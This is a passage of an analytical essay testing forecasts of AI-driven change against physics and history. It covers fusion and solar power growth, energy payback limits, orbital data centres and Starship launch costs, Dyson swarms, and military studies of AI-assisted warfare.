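AI has already helped with some problems in fusion research. The most common type of experimental reactor, the tokamak, uses magnets to hold a gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. The gas is unstable, and engineers used to design a separate controller for each shape they wanted it to take. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne trained an AI in a simulator to control the gas, then let it run the 19 magnetic coils of a real tokamak. It held the gas in several shapes, including two separate blobs. In 2024 a team led from Princeton used AI at a tokamak in San Diego to predict a damaging instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and avoid it.

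Both results improve experiments, but a power station also needs walls that survive years of bombardment, a supply of fuel and a way to turn the heat into cheap electricity. Suppose a fusion programme needs 5 years of design and analysis, then 15 years of building and testing. If AI made the design work 100 times as fast and changed nothing else, the programme would still take just over 15 years. AI might save more time by improving simulations so that engineers have to build fewer test machines. A forecaster who expects fusion to arrive much sooner should say which machines engineers will be able to skip.

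Materials research has the same problem. In 2023 DeepMind used AI to predict 2.2 million new crystal structures and picked out about 380,000 as the most stable. Laboratories elsewhere had independently made 736 of the predicted materials. Researchers at a robotic laboratory in Berkeley then reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days, but chemists including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. A list of stable crystals can save chemists a lot of searching, but they still have to find out which crystals would make a good battery and how to manufacture them by the tonne.

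Past forecasts of fusion have been far too optimistic. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. When governments agreed in 2006 to build ITER, a giant tokamak in France that will not generate electricity, they expected it to start operating in 2016. In 2024 the project announced a new schedule in which research would start in 2034, still ten years away.

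Claims that fusion has succeeded also need careful reading. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired lasers carrying 2.05 megajoules at a fuel pellet and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy out, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. A useful forecast would therefore specify net electricity delivered to customers over at least a year. Even a plant that met this test would add little to the world's supply. A 1 GW plant running 90% of the time generates about 8 TWh a year, so fusion would need more than 350 such plants to supply a tenth of the electricity the world uses today.

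Forecasts of ordinary nuclear power failed even though the technology worked. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had just over 100. Demand grew more slowly than planners expected, construction costs rose and the public turned against new plants. More recently, the owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia expected two new reactors to start in 2016 and 2017. They started in 2023 and 2024, at more than twice the planned cost. Such delays aren't inevitable, since France built about 50 reactors in about 15 years. Construction robots and AI engineers might bring other countries closer to France's pace, if regulators and local residents allow the plants to be built.

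### Why forecasts of solar power were too low

Solar power, by contrast, has grown faster than forecast. In 2009, when the world had 23 GW of solar capacity, the IEA's main scenario showed it reaching 244 GW in 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. For years afterwards, the agency's scenarios showed annual installations levelling off, while actual installations kept rising.

In fairness to the IEA, its scenarios are conditional. Of the current ones, one includes only policies already in force, another adds those that governments have firmly developed, and a third works backwards from a climate target (Evans 2026, *IEA*). Many governments adopted stronger solar policies after 2009, which the agency had not assumed. But policy can't explain the whole error, because forecasters were also much too pessimistic about cost. Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford examined 2,905 projections of solar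 costs for 2010 to 2020 from the large computer models used in climate research. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over a decade, that rate cuts costs by 80%, compared with 23% at the average projected rate.

A much simpler method did better. Wright's law is the regularity that unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

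> cost now = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)^(number of doublings)

The cost of solar panels has fallen by at least 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, a high learning rate compared with the 10 to 20% typical across industries. If cumulative production reaches ten times its current level, which is 3.3 doublings, the cost would fall by about 52% at a learning rate of 20%, or by 69% at 30%. Wright's law, which assumes a constant learning rate, gave the best forecasts when Béla Nagy and colleagues compared several such rules on 62 technologies in 2013.

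A rival rule, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year, forecast almost as well as Wright's law. The two are hard to tell apart because production has usually grown at a steady rate, so each doubling of output has taken about the same time. If robots suddenly made output double every year, Wright's law would predict a collapse in costs within a few years, while the rival rule would predict the usual slow decline. The historical data contain few cases like this, so we should be less sure of Wright's law in an industrial explosion than in ordinary times.

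Wright's law also fails for some technologies. American nuclear plants became more expensive as companies built more of them. Factories make solar panels by the million, so engineers can try an improvement and see the result within weeks. Each nuclear reactor is a large project on its own site, often with its own design changes, and builders may wait years to use what they learned. Most designs for fusion plants resemble fission reactors in this respect, so a forecaster shouldn't assume fusion will have the learning rate of solar panels.

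An accurate forecast of electricity's cost is not enough to predict how much people will use. European estimates suggest that when the price of electricity halves, industry eventually uses 68 to 101% more and households use 44 to 47% more. By the lower industrial estimate, the price would have to fall more than 20-fold for industrial use to rise tenfold. Cheaper solar panels alone can't lower the price that much, because customers also pay for grids and storage. A tenfold rise by 2050 would therefore need a large new source of demand, such as automated industry.

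Construction would also have to speed up, because reaching ten times the electricity of 2025 means adding an average of about 10,300 TWh a year for 25 years, 17 times the record increase in solar output. Official forecasters expect far less. According to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*, the IEA expects electricity use to nearly double by 2050. The agency has underestimated solar before, which is a reason to think this forecast is also too low. But its scenarios differ in government policy and don't consider changes in how much work machines can do, so they are no guide to electricity use under full automation.

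### The limit from energy payback

However cheap robots become, building a power system takes energy. The energy payback time is the time a system takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. Suppose the world's solar panels have a payback time of T years. If their owners spend all the energy on building more panels, they can add an equal number in T years, and the new panels start contributing as soon as they are up. Nothing can grow faster than this on its own energy:

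> growth rate ≤ 1 / T
>
> doubling time ≥ 0.69 × T

The shortest time in which solar power can double is its energy payback time multiplied by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2, used because growth is continuous). Binder calculates a payback time of about 1.6 years for today's solar industry, counting the energy that all its suppliers use. Solar power can therefore double no faster than about every 13 months, even if labour is free. Engineers who add up the energy used to make each part of a panel usually get a payback time of around a year, which would allow a doubling in just over eight months.

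Solar power grows much more slowly than energy payback alone would allow because energy is only a small part of a panel's cost. Most of the money goes on labour and equipment, so investors wait several times longer to get their money back than the panel takes to generate the energy used to make it. Cheap robots would remove much of that difference.

The limit rules out some forecasts, such as a tenfold increase in solar power in one year, which would require a payback time of about five months or less. It does allow ten times as much electricity by 2050. A solar-powered world with a payback time of 1.6 years could grow that fast by putting about a seventh of its output into making new panels, plus a little to replace old ones. Today's panels already meet that requirement, so energy payback would not prevent this growth.

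### A solar system that doubles in 16 days

Binder has also worked out how short the payback time could become. His design is exploratory engineering, in which he uses known physics and assumes decades of improvement in manufacturing. Most of an ordinary panel's weight is there to keep it working outdoors for 25 years. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, a panel needs to last only one year, so it can be very light.

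The panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre. Machines roll it out on the ground and pin it down with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so well that each layer can be half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Batteries made from iron ore store power for the night, and aluminium lines carry the power 1,000 km to the people or machines that use it.

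| Part | Energy to build it, in megajoules per watt delivered |
|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 |
| Cables, converters and transmission lines | 0.57 |
| Storage | 0.17 |
| Total | 0.90 |

One watt is one joule per second, so a system that took 0.9 million joules per watt to build produces that much energy in about 0.9 million seconds, or 10.4 days. Nearly two thirds of the energy used to build it goes into moving the power, so this time depends heavily on distance. Right beside the panels, it would be 4.3 days with storage.

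By the formula above, a payback of 10.4 days would allow the system to double about every week. But somebody also has to build the smelters, factories and vehicles that make the system. In a slow-growing economy, a smelter's own energy cost is spread over decades of aluminium and hardly counts. In a fast-growing one, most smelters are new and have made little aluminium so far, so each tonne carries a larger share of the smelter's cost. Binder finds that the payback time, in days, becomes 10.4 + 154g, where g is the growth rate per day. Growth still can't exceed one divided by the payback time:

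> g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

The solution is a growth rate of about 5.4% a day, with a payback time of nearly 19 days and a doubling time of 13 days. Materials also spend time in furnaces, and new factories take time to build and warm up. Including those delays raises the doubling time to 16 days. If every step in the supply chain also had to wait up to 12 days for transport, doubling would take up to about a month, depending on the version of the design.

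The result is fairly robust to an error in any one assumption. One of the boldest is that the delivery vehicles take 19 times less energy to build, for the work they do, than today's trucking industry would suggest. Using today's figure instead lengthens the 13-day doubling time by less than three days. Many assumptions would have to be much too optimistic for the doubling time to be years rather than weeks.

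Several of them are unproven, though. Manufacturers don't yet make this kind of double perovskite panel at scale, and the cells would have to survive a year outdoors behind very thin plastic. Researchers have run the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours. Binder used Claude to help design the system and estimate how light each factory could be, and nobody has built such a factory. His biggest assumption is that there will be as many capable robots as the job needs. Without them, laying and replacing the film would be unworkable. At good sites the panels would deliver about 40 watts per square metre on average, so generating ten times today's electricity would take more than 800,000 square kilometres of film, an area larger than Turkey. The robots would have to replace all of it every year.

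Some materials would also run short. Known reserves of caesium, an ingredient of the perovskite layers, would be enough for about 60 terawatts (TW) of this system, and iodine reserves for about 70 TW. Tin would run out before 1,000 TW. Manufacturers could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder thinks designs without caesium should be possible. A tenfold increase in electricity use, from today's average of about 3.3 TW to 33 TW, would stay below all these limits. But a single set of panels would use about half the world's caesium reserves, so recyclers would have to recover nearly all of that caesium every year.

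The 16-day limit also applies only to energy. Robots and computer chips have longer supply chains than plastic film, and Binder says they might grow more slowly. His tables for present-day technology support this, since even with free energy the fully automated economy could double in about five and a half months instead of seven. Better solar panels would help, but other industries would soon hold growth back. It would be a serious mistake to expect the whole economy to double every two weeks because solar power could.

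### What different automation dates imply for 2050

For a forecast about 2050, slower growth is a safer assumption. Take the four-year first doubling of electricity from the model of the American economy, followed by a doubling every two years to allow for the switch to solar power. The result depends enormously on the year in which full automation arrives:

| Full automation | Years left before 2050 | Doublings | Electricity in 2050, as a multiple of today's |
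|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20 | 9 | 512 |
| 2040 | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| 2045 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

These multiples don't include ordinary growth before automation. If electricity use kept growing at the pace the IEA expects until 2045, the last figure would be about 5, still half of what the tenfold forecast requires.

The figure of 512 shouldn't be taken literally. It means about 1,700 TW, which is well past the limits for caesium, iodine and tin and would require covering more than a quarter of the Earth's land with panels. Long before then, people would object to losing the land, or companies would run out of profitable uses for the power, unless they moved their industry and its solar panels into orbit. With automation in 2030, the tenfold forecast would almost certainly come true, but we can't tell from the table how far beyond tenfold the world would go.

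Averaging such numbers is also a bad idea. A forecaster who thought the three dates equally likely would get an average of 177 times today's electricity, nearly all of it from the row for 2030, while the median would be 16. Moving the earliest date from 2030 to 2032 would halve the 512 in that row and cut the average to about 92, but the chance of at least a tenfold increase would stay at two in three. The probability of passing a stated threshold is therefore a much better summary than an expected amount of electricity.

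## Testing forecasts about space

SpaceX, Google, Blue Origin and some smaller firms already plan to put AI data centres in orbit, where solar panels can work almost around the clock. Other forecasts go much further and include a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, or probes that fly to other stars and build copies of themselves there. Engineers can already estimate the price and weight of an orbital data centre, but for the swarm and the probes they can rely on little besides physics.

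### Data centres in orbit

The attraction of putting data centers in space is steady power. A satellite that follows the line between day and night hardly ever enters the Earth's shadow, so its panels collect three to five times as much energy as the same panels at a good site on the ground. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates how far launch prices would have to fall for the extra energy to justify the cost of launch.

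On the ground, a data centre with no grid connection needs about $5,590 worth of solar panels, batteries and gas backup for each kilowatt of continuous power. In orbit, panels like those on SpaceX's Starlink communication satellites would cost only $1,198 per kilowatt, but they weigh 17.56 kg:

> cost in orbit = $1,198 + 17.56 kg × launch cost per kg

At today's launch cost of about $1,500 per kg, the total is about $27,500, nearly five times the cost on the ground. At $250 per kg, the two costs are equal. At around $50 per kg, Forethought finds that solar power in orbit would be cheaper than any source now available on Earth if it is used there. Beaming the power down would cost extra.

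The $250 threshold assumes that the ground site can burn gas when the sun isn't shining. A site that ran only on solar panels and batteries would cost about $20,300 per kilowatt, and orbit would be cheaper at launch prices up to nearly $1,100 per kg.

But power is a fairly small part of the bill. The computing hardware for a 1 GW data centre costs about $25.6 billion wherever it goes. Forethought's totals for five years, including that hardware, are much closer together than the power costs:

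| Data centre (1 GW) | Launch cost per kg | Five-year cost, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| On Earth, connected to the grid | None | 37.6 |
| On Earth, with its own solar and gas | None | 36.8 |
| In orbit, conservative case | $250 | 48.2 |
| In orbit, middle case | $100 | 35.0 |
| In orbit, optimistic case | $50 | 30.3 |

At $250 per kg, the power is competitive but the data centre isn't. The whole project breaks even at around $100 per kg, where it saves about 5%. At $50 per kg, with much lighter equipment, it saves 18%.

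A satellite can shed heat only by radiating it, because there is no air in orbit to carry it away. The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) warns that cooling could be a major engineering challenge. Forethought is more optimistic. One square metre of white-painted panel at 20°C, radiating from both sides, gives off about 770 watts and absorbs about 137 from the Sun and the Earth, which leaves 633 watts of cooling. The panel weighs 3.6 kg with its pipes and pumps, so it removes about 175 watts per kilogram. The radiators on the International Space Station, a 1990s design that runs much colder, remove about 13 watts per kilogram. On these figures, cooling would make up only 2 to 5% of the total cost.

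Nobody has flown radiators this light at the necessary scale. Forethought estimates that, at a launch cost of $100 per kg, cooling would add $3.5 billion per gigawatt if engineers couldn't improve on the 1990s design. That is about twice what the middle case saves.

Repairs are another problem. Technicians replace failed chips on Earth but not in orbit, where each failed chip's share of the panels and radiators goes to waste. Using failure data from Meta, Forethought assumes that 9% of chips fail each year, so 38% will have failed after five years. It therefore adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips.

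A reader commenting on *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it generous to assume that chips fail no more often in space than on Earth. The reader also pointed out that chips still useful after five years could keep working on the ground, whereas those in orbit would be lost with their satellites. Both criticisms are fair. But a 38% surcharge is rather high for a 9% failure rate, because most of the chips that fail will have worked for some of the five years, so the satellites would lose only about a fifth of their total computing over that time.

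Links between satellites are also too slow for training the largest models, so the first orbital data centres would probably only run finished models for users. Forethought concludes that, without transformative AI, data centres in orbit are unlikely to provide a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030. It considers it credible that much or even most of the new capacity could go into space during the 2030s.

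Transformative AI might not speed up the move to space. In the newsletter version of its report, Forethought guesses that AI could, but adds that companies in a hurry to grow might burn the Earth's oil and gas first.

### Musk's dates and Starship's progress

By May 2026 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, was saying that space would be the cheapest place to put AI "within two years, maybe three", which means 2028 or 2029. In July he promised large-scale deployment by 2028, according to *Data centers in space* (Giella, 2026). By November he was aiming for a first launch in the third quarter of 2027 and massive scale by 2029, according to *Musk targets 3Q27 launch for Nvidia-powered space data centers* (Liang, 2026). SpaceX has been more cautious with investors, and its stock-market filing gave 2028 as the earliest date, according to *Musk Says Nvidia Data Centers Hit Orbit in 2027* (Ehsan, 2026).

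Others expect a longer wait. Karen Howard of the GAO told Giella that orbital data centres big enough to replace large ones on the ground would arrive in the mid-2030s. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, thinks it "highly unlikely" that they will make economic sense in the next decade or two. Musk sells rocket launches and Garman sells computing on the ground, so I give Howard's estimate more weight than theirs.

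Musk's dates depend on Starship, SpaceX's giant two-stage rocket. A booster lifts the upper stage, called the ship, which then flies on to orbit. SpaceX wants to catch both stages with mechanical arms on the launch tower and fly them again soon afterwards. Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its 14th flight, according to *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* (Boyle, 2026).

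On Starship's 15th flight, in November, the tower caught a returning ship for the first time, after about 22 hours in space. The booster was also meant to return to the tower, but it diverted to the Gulf of Mexico after a low-fuel alarm. Wall (2026), in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*, notes that SpaceX has reused boosters on two flights but hasn't yet shown that it can refly either stage quickly. The next flight won't show this either, because SpaceX plans to use two new vehicles, as Lausson (2026) reports in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant*.

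The biggest doubt about Starship is its heat shield. In July Dan Rasky, a former NASA engineer who studied heat shields for nearly four decades, called it a "dead-end" for full and rapid reuse (Lapointe, 2026, *Starship's Heat Shield Looked Great After Flight 13*). The November catch showed that a ship can survive the return from orbit, but Greenwood (2026) cautions in *What Elon Musk's SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions* that it didn't show the ship could fly again straight away.

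Musk also wants 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030. Starship has flown four times since early 2026, so reaching 10,000 a year would take more than 11 doublings, about one every four months. SpaceX's launches of all kinds rose from 25 in 2020 to 165 in 2025, doubling about every 22 months.

US regulators currently allow 145 Starship launches a year, which Forethought thinks would be enough for about half a gigawatt of computing. Giella cites an estimate by the Innovation for Cool Earth Forum, a climate conference, that serving 10% of AI's projected 2030 demand from orbit would take at least 700 launches a year, almost five times the current limit.

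By 2029, a few demonstration satellites for computing seem likely, but having a large share of the world's computing in orbit seems very unlikely. A forecast should state the share, because some computing already happens in orbit. The start-up Starcloud put an Nvidia chip in orbit in 2025, and a group of Chinese satellites has run a language model there.

### Two ways to forecast launch costs

Forethought works out future launch costs from how many times each part of Starship can fly. It assumes that a complete rocket costs $90 million to build and that operations add $5 million a flight, or a little less once reuse becomes routine.

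| Flights per booster | Flights per ship | Launch cost per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | $228 |
| 10 | 10 | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | $51 |
| 100 | 100 | $19 |

With ten flights each, the building cost comes to $9 million a flight. Adding $5 million for operations and dividing by a payload of 150 tonnes gives $93 per kg. Boosters of SpaceX's older Falcon rocket typically fly about 15 times, and the record is 33, but they never reach orbital speed. Starship's upper stage has to survive a much hotter return, so ten flights may be harder for it to reach. The figures here are also SpaceX's own costs, and a company with no serious competitor doesn't have to pass its savings on to customers.

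A learning curve gives much later dates. Suppose launch costs follow Wright's law and fall by 20% each time the total mass ever launched doubles, a rate at the top of the usual range for industries. The number of doublings needed is:

> doublings = ln(1,500 ÷ target cost) ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.8)

If the mass launched doubles every 22 months, as SpaceX's launches did between 2020 and 2025, the dates are as follows:

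| Target cost per kg | Doublings needed | Total mass launched, as a multiple of today's | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 8 | 260 | 2041 |
| $100 | 12 | 4,500 | 2049 |
| $50 | 15 | 39,000 | 2054 |

At a learning rate of 10%, even $250 would take 17 doublings, or until about 2058.

The two methods disagree because a reusable ship would be a sudden improvement, which a smooth curve can't predict. Forethought's table shows what happens if the improvement comes, but doesn't give its probability. For a forecast to 2050, it is therefore most useful to estimate the probability that ships will fly ten or more times without major repairs. If they do so soon, launches could reach $100 per kg in the early 2030s. If they never do, launches may not reach that level until around 2050, unless automated factories greatly speed up rocket production. If the mass launched doubled every year, the 15 doublings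 needed to reach $50 per kg would take only 15 years.

Even with cheap launches, orbital computing wouldn't quickly become important to the world's energy supply. In Forethought's slower scenario, 1,095 launches put 4 GW of computing in orbit. At the same capacity per launch, maintaining a fleet that used a tenth as much electricity as the world does now would take about 18,000 launches a year if satellites last five years. That fleet would use only 1% as much electricity as the world would in 2050 under the first section's forecast of a tenfold increase.

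### Taking Mercury apart

A Dyson swarm, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, is a huge number of solar collectors that orbit the Sun and catch much of its light. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then both at Oxford, worked out how people might build one. They wanted to know how hard it would be to settle other galaxies. According to Epoch AI, they combined a 1980s design for self-replicating probes with a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe.

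The project would go roughly like this:

1. Machines set up one square kilometre of solar collectors to power mining on Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in metal.
2. Launchers on the surface throw the mined material into space.
3. Factories turn it into more collectors, which provide power for more mining.
4. The cycle continues until the machines have used up the planet.
5. The finished swarm powers launchers that send probes to other galaxies, where the probes build copies of themselves.

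Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into useful energy, that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material off the planet, and that half of the material is usable. They also assume that turning mined material into working collectors takes five years. On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury would take 31 years, with most of the mass coming out in the last four.

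Rough arithmetic shows why it could grow so fast. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square kilometre of collectors receives about 9 GW of sunlight. It turns this into 3 GW of power and uses 0.3 GW of that to lift material. A kilogram needs about 9 megajoules to escape Mercury's gravity, so 0.3 GW can lift about a million tonnes a year, half of it usable. Spreading half of Mercury over a whole sphere around the Sun allows about 3,900 tonnes for each square kilometre of collectors. One square kilometre could therefore lift enough material in a year for more than 130 others.

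The finished swarm would have far more energy than it needed. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun gives off in less than 80 minutes. The title refers to the six hours the Sun takes to give off enough energy to launch the probes.

The hard part is automation. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that machines will be able to do any task that people can do. The machines would have to mine, refine metal, make electronics and repair one another on Mercury, with almost no supplies from Earth. Nobody knows how small or simple a factory could be if it had to make its own computer chips from rock.

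Under the plan's own assumptions, a complete swarm could not be finished by 2050, because a project that takes 31 years would have had to start by 2019. The five-year delay accounts for most of that time. If the machines could turn rock into working collectors in one year, the whole project would take roughly ten years and could start as late as 2040. Nobody has built such a machine, so there is no good evidence for either the five-year or the one-year delay.

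Predicting a partial Dyson swarm is very different from predicting a complete one. If the project started in 2030 with the five-year delay, only about a billionth of the swarm would be in place by 2050, but that would generate tens of thousands of times as much electricity as the world uses now. A forecaster who predicts "a Dyson swarm by 2050" should therefore say what share of the Sun's light it will catch.

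The "near-light-speed spacecraft" in Cotra's prediction also need a stated size and speed. At half the speed of light, a one-gram craft carries about as much energy as a 1 GW power station generates in four hours. A one-tonne craft at that speed carries as much energy as the world's electricity use over seven weeks. At 99% of the speed of light, it carries more than five years' worth. Both a tiny craft pushed by lasers and a probe carrying a factory could count, but the tiny craft would be far easier to build.

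### Adding assumptions about AI

Armstrong and Sandberg's exploratory engineering starts from known physics and assumes the necessary automation, without asking how long a particular kind of AI would take to develop it. Epoch AI proposes to fill that gap in three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
2. State the assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think, how much computing power each one needs and what physical machines they control.
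3. Estimate how long those workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Researchers could then vary the assumptions and see how the answer changes. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could build.

Starship's heat shield shows how this might work on a smaller problem. Starship flew about every eight weeks between July and November 2026. If engineers needed 20 more flights to make the shield fully reusable, the work would take about three years at that pace. A million AI engineers might redesign the shield overnight after each flight, but they would still have to wait for the next rocket. If they also ran the factory and launch site well enough to fly every two weeks, the 20 flights would take about nine months. If better simulations then halved the number of flights, the work would take less than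 five months. In this example, the AI's abilities in the physical world matter much more than how quickly it thinks.

One objection is that we can't predict what a superintelligent AI would do. Epoch AI answers that we can start with AIs that match top human experts. If a billion of those could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. That is a good answer when the estimate is short. But if expert-level AIs would need 50 years, smarter ones might find a quicker way, so a long estimate can't rule out an early date.

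### Sound physics and missed dates

Epoch AI's case for exploratory engineering rests partly on two successes. One is Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets, described in the first section. The other is Arthur C. Clarke's 1945 proposal to relay radio and telephone signals around the world through three satellites, each staying above a fixed point on the equator. Engineers put the idea into practice about 19 years later.

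Clarke was much less accurate about the details. In a letter to a magazine earlier in 1945, he guessed that such satellites were perhaps half a century away, about 30 years too long. He also imagined space stations with crews on board, partly because the radio valves of the time kept burning out. Transistors soon made the crews unnecessary, and the Cold War brought government money into rocketry much sooner than he expected.

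Epoch AI admits that it selected its examples and that a list of failures might look far worse. The best-known failed forecasts about space were mostly wrong about cost and timing. In the early 1970s NASA expected the Space Shuttle to fly about 50 times a year at around $10 million a flight, or roughly $55 million in 2010 dollars. It never flew more than nine times in a year. Over its 135 flights the programme cost about $1.5 billion a flight in 2010 dollars, though unlike NASA's estimate that figure includes development. The shuttle did reach orbit, return and fly again, as its designers had said it would. But technicians had to inspect and repair thousands of heat-shield tiles between flights, and the fastest turnaround was 54 days. Starship's designers face a similar problem.

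A 1969 plan to send people to Mars failed for a different reason, a lack of government funding. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun presented it that August, two weeks after the first astronauts to walk on the Moon had returned. He proposed a launch in November 1981 and a landing in 1982. The technology was probably within reach of a programme as large as Apollo, but NASA's share of federal spending fell from more than 4% in 1966 to about 1% in 1975, and President Nixon approved the shuttle instead. Musk said in 2017 that he hoped to send people to Mars in 2024, but Starship did not reach orbit until 2026.

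These failures are also a selected sample, which leaves out successes such as Apollo. In 1961, when the United States had only 15 minutes of human spaceflight experience, President Kennedy set a goal of landing on the Moon before the end of the decade. NASA did it in 1969. Engineers understood a Moon landing in 1961 no better than they understood a Mars landing in 1969. The main difference was that Congress kept paying for Apollo until it succeeded.

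Even when exploratory engineering shows that a project is feasible, its completion date depends on when work starts, how often engineers can test, and whether funding continues. Forecasters already have some evidence on all three for data centres in orbit. For a swarm around the Sun, they would first have to estimate when machines will be able to run a mine and a factory without people.

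## Testing forecasts about military power

Major weapons can take decades to develop, so armed forces and the institutes that advise them publish forecasts of war 15 or 25 years ahead. In some of these forecasts superintelligent machines run the fighting, while in others AI mainly helps officers process data faster. We need to know how capable each author expects AI to be before we compare the forecasts.

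### The AI behind each forecast

*Exploring the Future Operating Environment*, a 2024 paper about war between 2035 and 2050, assumes the most capable AI of the forecasts in this section. Keith Dear, the founder of the company Cassi AI, wrote it for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. He takes his dates from the forecasting site Metaculus, with weak AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2032. By superintelligence he means AI that surpasses people at all tasks, including those that need dexterity. He therefore expects machines to lead in every military decision throughout the period, and weapons to operate without human crews long before 2050.

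Dear gives probabilities for many of his claims, which makes them easier to examine. He puts 70% on AI that researches, invents and builds better than people can, and 40% on machines ending states' dependence on people to create wealth and enlarge their armed forces by 2050. If the second event requires the first, these figures imply a 57% chance of the second given the first. Overall, he thinks states will more likely than not still need workers and soldiers in 2050.

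The US Space Force expects much less. In April 2026 it published *Future Operating Environment 2040*, on the threats it foresees, and *Objective Force 2040*, on the force it wants. Defense One's *Space Force's 2040 vision* (2026) quotes the service's plan to operate at "machine speed" with AI and autonomous systems, "while maintaining the primacy of human judgment for critical decisions". The service's planners expect that no major war will alter the state system before 2040 and that the global balance of power will survive.

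The planners' satellite forecasts also imply fairly ordinary industrial growth. The United States has about 12,000 working satellites, and the planners expect it to have more than 30,000 in 2040, a rise of about 7% a year. They expect China's total to grow from about 1,600 to 21,000, or about 20% a year. Over the same 14 years, an industry that doubled its output every year would grow about 16,000-fold.

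Military officials often deny that such documents are predictions. In *Remarks by CSO Gen. Chance Saltzman at the 2026 Space Symposium*, General Chance Saltzman (2026), then head of the Space Force, said that the study of 2040 was not an intelligence assessment and would certainly get some things wrong. He used the same speech to ask for thousands more staff. US Space Command, which runs military operations in space, published its own study of 2040 in July. Breaking Defense's *Space war 2040* quotes an official who says that study isn't meant to be "predictive", and a critic, Jessica West of the Canadian research group Project Ploughshares, who calls it "a warfighting concept dressed as a futures document". A plan can be useful without being a forecast, but it isn't evidence of what will probably happen.

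The UK Ministry of Defence's *Future Operating Environments 2040* (2026) calls superintelligence feasible by 2040. But it lists a world in which superintelligence has replaced AGI, and only some actors have adopted it, among its "high impact, low probability" bets. It gives no numbers, so readers can't tell whether "low" means 2% or 20%. Its "good bets" are features that appear in all five future worlds it examines. One is that states will find it hard to keep a technological lead.

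The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045* predicts that AGI will revolutionise research if anyone develops it, but gives no date for its development. *A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045* criticises the study for unclear methods and for paying too little attention to disruptive change.

The official studies are most useful if AI remains one important technology among several until 2050. Someone who thinks this has a 60% chance of happening could use the studies for that scenario, and would need a separate forecast for the other 40%.

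### How 2047 became 2040

Dear supports his dates with the 2023 survey of AI researchers described earlier. He reports that it gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, "down thirteen years from 2060" in the previous survey. But thirteen years before 2060 is 2047, which is also the date on the AI Impacts page he cites. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the published version of the survey, gives 2047 too.

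The seven-year difference matters because Dear uses the date to argue that experts expect such AI in the first five years of his period, while the correct date falls in the last five. He also equates the survey's milestone, machines that outperform people at every task, with weak AGI, which he describes as reaching the 75th percentile of human capabilities. On Metaculus, the 75th percentile refers only to a score on the mathematics section of the SAT.

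Another of his numbers fails a similar check. He values the minerals in the asteroid Psyche at $10 quadrillion, which he says is 70,000 times the world's output in 2023. World output that year was about $105 trillion, so the ratio is about 95. The usually quoted value is $10,000 quadrillion, so his figure is apparently too low by a factor of a thousand.

Journalists make such mistakes too. Defense One reported in April 2026 that the Space Force expected 30,000 American satellites "by 2024", while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Lays Out Vision For What It Thinks It Needs* gives the correct year, 2040. That misprint is harmless because 2024 had already passed. Misreporting the survey date as 2040 instead of 2047 is more likely to mislead, because 2040 is plausible and other authors could easily copy it. The earlier date may prove closer to the truth, but the researchers said 2047.

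### Faster decisions and autonomous weapons

AI could give a country a military advantage by helping its forces find targets and act on them sooner, or by controlling weapons that would otherwise need a pilot. Recent wars provide some evidence for both.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Checking each target for an hour would have required 42 officers working around the clock.

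One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played.

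Nobody outside the investigation can yet say how much AI contributed to the deaths. If the main cause was old intelligence, a faster system makes the problem worse because it leaves less time to notice which targets on a list are wrong. The count of a thousand targets measures activity rather than military success, and because American forces were already far stronger than Iran's, it doesn't show how much Maven added. Iran could still hit back. Breaking Defense reports that General Stephen Whiting, who led US Space Command, told reporters that events in the Middle East had shown the danger to the ground stations that satellites depend on.

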